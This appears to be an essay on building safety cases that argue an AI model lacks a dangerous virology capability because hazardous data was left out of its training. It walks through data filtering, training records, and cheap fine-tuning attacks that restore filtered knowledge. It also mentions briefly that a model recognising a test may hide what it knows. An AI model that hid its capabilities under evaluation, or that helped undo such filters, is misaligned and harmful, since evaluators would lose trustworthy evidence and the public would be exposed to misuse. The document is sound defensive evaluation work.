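*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as an example the claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". It lists refusal training as support for claims of this kind, but fine-tuning can remove refusals. Missing data is a better candidate. An argument from missing data to missing ability needs five premises:

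1. The excluded data covers the hazardous material.
2. The training record is complete, back to random parameters.
3. The hazardous task needs that material.
4. Nobody can restore the missing knowledge within a stated budget of data and computation.
5. The deployed product does not supply it through context, search or tools.

The first two premises establish the isolation claim, and the other three lead from there to the inability claim.

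### Coverage

A developer can estimate how much hazardous text its filter misses by having experts label a sample of its training documents. It also has to know which text contributes most to the dangerous capability. *Bergson* (2026) presents software that traces a model's abilities to individual tokens of training text. In one test, its developers fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP forget set, and estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's performance on biosecurity. Retraining without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 without a random tenth. A developer could use such estimates to check that its filter catches the most influential passages.

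However, no list of hazards is complete. A dangerous method may follow from two papers that are each harmless alone, and governments may keep some methods secret, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater of their template.

A developer can exclude more data than seems necessary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested this on models trained on protein sequences. Excluding proteins from human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the data, raised a 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, raised that loss by 0.161 and hardly affected performance on other proteins. Text can't be divided this cleanly, so a broad text filter also removes useful biology.

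### Gaps in the record

The best evidence for the second premise is a training record that starts from random parameters, supported by replay or proofs. Informal descriptions can easily be wrong. For example, the 3.29-billion-parameter model GPT-1900 supposedly learned only from text written before 1900, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists it with that cutoff in a comparison of historical models. But according to the description of a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version "includes some post-1900 data".

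Few developers of existing models could produce a complete record, and a record that ends with pretraining would omit the fine-tuning data, including any text that other models generated for it. Without a complete record, the evaluator can still use tests alone to assess the claim that the model lacks the capability, but she should require a wider margin of safety because she has no independent reason to expect the model to fail tests she didn't run.

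### Working out what was left out

The third premise fails if a model can derive information that was not in its training data. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes testing this by removing a result from a model, along with any information that would reveal it, and checking whether the model can derive the result again.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a similar test with 20 well-known algorithms. They used unlearning to suppress one algorithm at a time in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, then gave the models programming problems with time limits that required a method as fast as the suppressed algorithm. The models could run code and received comments on failed attempts.

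For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models recovered the method without hints in 128 trials each. The best model, Gemma 4, found Dijkstra's method for shortest routes in 88% of trials but never found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. When the prompt described Strassen's method step by step, Gemma succeeded in 88% of trials, so it could still use the idea.

These results could be wrong in either direction. Unlearning often leaves knowledge in place, so some recoveries may have been recall, and the models had forgotten Dijkstra's method least. Unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities, which may explain some failures. Gemma's score on a mathematics test fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned one of the nine algorithms that no model recovered. The models were also small, and as Zhao and colleagues note, larger AI systems have already discovered algorithms that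 beat the best human designs on some tasks. The failures of a 12-billion-parameter model are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models.

Models trained only on old text avoid the problems of unlearning. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of GPT-1900 trained to explain why experiments such as the photoelectric effect contradict 19th-century physics. However, rewarding a model for good explanations gives it information about the answer, and this version was apparently built on the standard GPT-1900, which had seen some later text.

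Re-derivation is probably easier in computing than in virology, because a model can test its guesses by running code, while finding out how a mutation changes a virus usually takes an experiment. Even so, protein models can predict some of these effects without viral data. In the tests on protein models, the predictions of a three-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins had a correlation of 0.141 with laboratory measurements on viral proteins. Fine-tuning it on measurements of non-viral proteins raised the correlation to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's correlation before any fine-tuning. For the family that includes influenza, leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the correlation by only 0.018, though the unfiltered model may have been poor at influenza anyway. A developer therefore has to test the third premise on the task it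 is worried about.

### The budget for restoring it

Someone who has the model's parameters can try to restore the missing knowledge. Google DeepMind's researchers argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that elicitation should match what a motivated bad actor would do, including fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation per answer. They concede that further improvement is always possible and that how much effort is enough is an open question. Goemans and colleagues would match the effort to the threat and, for the most demanding standard, continue until further rounds bring little improvement.

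The fourth premise needs a figure for the attacker's budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for tying its elicitation to attackers' resources, but suggested adding specifics such as the computation used for fine-tuning. No claim would hold if the budget were unlimited, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

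Computation can cost very little. Fine-tuning the three-billion-parameter protein model on the excluded proteins cost $47 to $79 and restored its ability to predict viral sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also estimates that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack costs about $50, and treats it as enough to reverse their filter. O'Brien and colleagues presented the attack mainly as evidence of resistance, but $50 would deter few attackers.

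A developer can reply, as O'Brien and colleagues do, that good training text is harder to get than computation. That is plausible for laboratory methods but not for viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public. Goemans and colleagues add that a government may have private data that no evaluator can match. The budget should therefore specify which text the attacker has and how much computation. It should also leave a margin for better attacks, particularly if the developer publishes the parameters, which can't be recalled later.

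A model that recognises a test may also hide what it knows. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Search, tools and pasted papers

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use information in a prompt. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises a finding that search and code tools make AI agents increasingly useful for biological design.

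The best evidence for the fifth premise is therefore a test of the whole product, with search, tools and filters switched on and off separately. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) points out that existing biology benchmarks don't identify which part of a deployed system changed an answer. Its method measures how benchmark scores change from a stated reference condition, but not how what people can do changes.

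A user can also paste virology papers into the prompt. In a discussion of GRAM, which trains a removable module for each sensitive subject, someone asked whether filtering is still useful once models can learn from context or derive missing knowledge. Roland and colleagues replied that it is, because the developer of a hosted model can monitor what users paste in, and because a model that has to read millions of tokens of virology first needs more computation than one that already knows it. The first reason doesn't apply to published parameters, which anyone can run unmonitored. The second is weaker if a few papers contain everything the user needs.

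### Confidence in the whole argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to judge confidence in Goemans and colleagues' template. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each claim and carrying it through the argument. If five premises each have a 90% probability, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. To guarantee 95% for all five together, each premise would need 99%. If a premise fails, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

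### A biology assistant without virology

A hypothetical company has trained a biology assistant with 30 billion parameters. It offers a hosted version that searches the scientific literature, and it plans to publish the parameters. The company says the assistant "contains no virology".

The evaluator first asks what the claim means. A biology assistant trained without any text that mentions viruses would be of little use, so the company narrows the excluded data to research on making viruses more dangerous and the laboratory methods specific to that work. The evaluator and the company also agree on a set of test tasks and a score that would count as dangerous.

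#### Records

She asks for the filter, the list of removed documents, and access to the remaining ones. Suppose her virologists read 3,000 of the remaining documents, chosen at random, and find nothing hazardous. By the same arithmetic as for an auditor's 300 failed tests, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the remaining documents are hazardous. If 400 million documents remain, up to 400,000 could still be hazardous, so she also has the virologists read the documents that the filter came closest to removing.

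The training record has to cover all training, from the random initial parameters through fine-tuning. It should name any model that wrote or edited training text. For the hosted version, the verifier also needs a list of what the search tool can reach.

#### Reference models

She asks the company to train three small models of three billion parameters each, using the assistant's training method, because training all three at full size would cost too much. The first uses the company's filter, the second uses a much stricter filter that she has checked, and the third uses no filter. If the company's filter works, the first model should perform like the second on virology and clearly worse than the third. If it performs like the third, the filter has achieved little, or the questions don't depend on the excluded data.

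Two models that are only guessing on 1,000 four-option questions will have scores that differ by more than about four percentage points in one test out of 20. She should treat a larger gap between the first two models as a sign of leakage and repeat the comparison with new training runs.

#### The relearning test

As a budget, she sets $10,000 of computation and 300 million tokens of published virology. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass needs

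6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

At the prices used for the protein models, that costs about $180, so $10,000 pays for more than 50 passes. The supply of text limits her more than the budget does. She should also try a smaller set chosen by experts.

She fine-tunes the two filtered small models in the same way and compares how soon each reaches the dangerous score. To separate what the models already knew from what fine-tuning taught them, she also tests them on facts that the fine-tuning text neither contains nor implies, as Deeb and Roger did.

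| Model with the company's filter | Model with the strict filter | Isolation claim | Inability claim at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays below the dangerous score | Stays below it | Consistent | Supported within the budget |
| Reaches it after 20 million tokens | Reaches it after 200 million | Refuted | Refuted |
| Reaches it after 200 million | Reaches it after 200 million | Consistent | Refuted |
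| Stays below it | Reaches it after 200 million | Doubtful, as something may be suppressing virology | Supported within the budget |

In the third row, the company is honest and its filter worked as intended, but the model is still unsafe to publish. She can't tell from the small models whether the assistant lacks the dangerous capability, so she repeats the fine-tuning on the full-sized model.

#### What would defeat the claim

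The isolation claim fails if the record shows that the company trained on excluded documents, or if its filtered model relearns virology much faster than the strictly filtered one. A gap in the record leaves the claim unproven. The inability claim fails if the full-sized assistant reaches the dangerous score within the budget, by fine-tuning or any other method. If it does so only with the search tool, the hosted version fails in its current form. The company could restrict the tool in that version, but anyone who downloads the parameters can attach another, so the evaluator should also test the published version with search.

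### Evidence for each reading

The table covers the four readings of the isolation claim and, in the last row, the inability claim.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A complete record from random parameters, with replay or proofs, and expert checks of the data | An excluded document in the record, or a long passage or canary that only excluded data could have supplied |
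| Counterfactual independence | Proof of provenance, or deletion of a module that influenced no other part; failing that, the same answers and relearning speed as reference models over several runs | A reliable difference from the reference models in either direction, including unusual refusals or slower relearning |
| Bounded similarity | A training method that guarantees the bound, or measured probabilities within 2^k times those of the reference model | An output whose probability exceeds the bound, such as a long memorised passage |
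| Behaviour | Excluded content in no more than the agreed share of answers, under the kind of access that users will have | A prompt within that access that brings out excluded content more often |
| Inability claim | Failure at the hazardous task after elicitation up to the stated budget, with search and tools switched on | Success at the task by any method within the budget |
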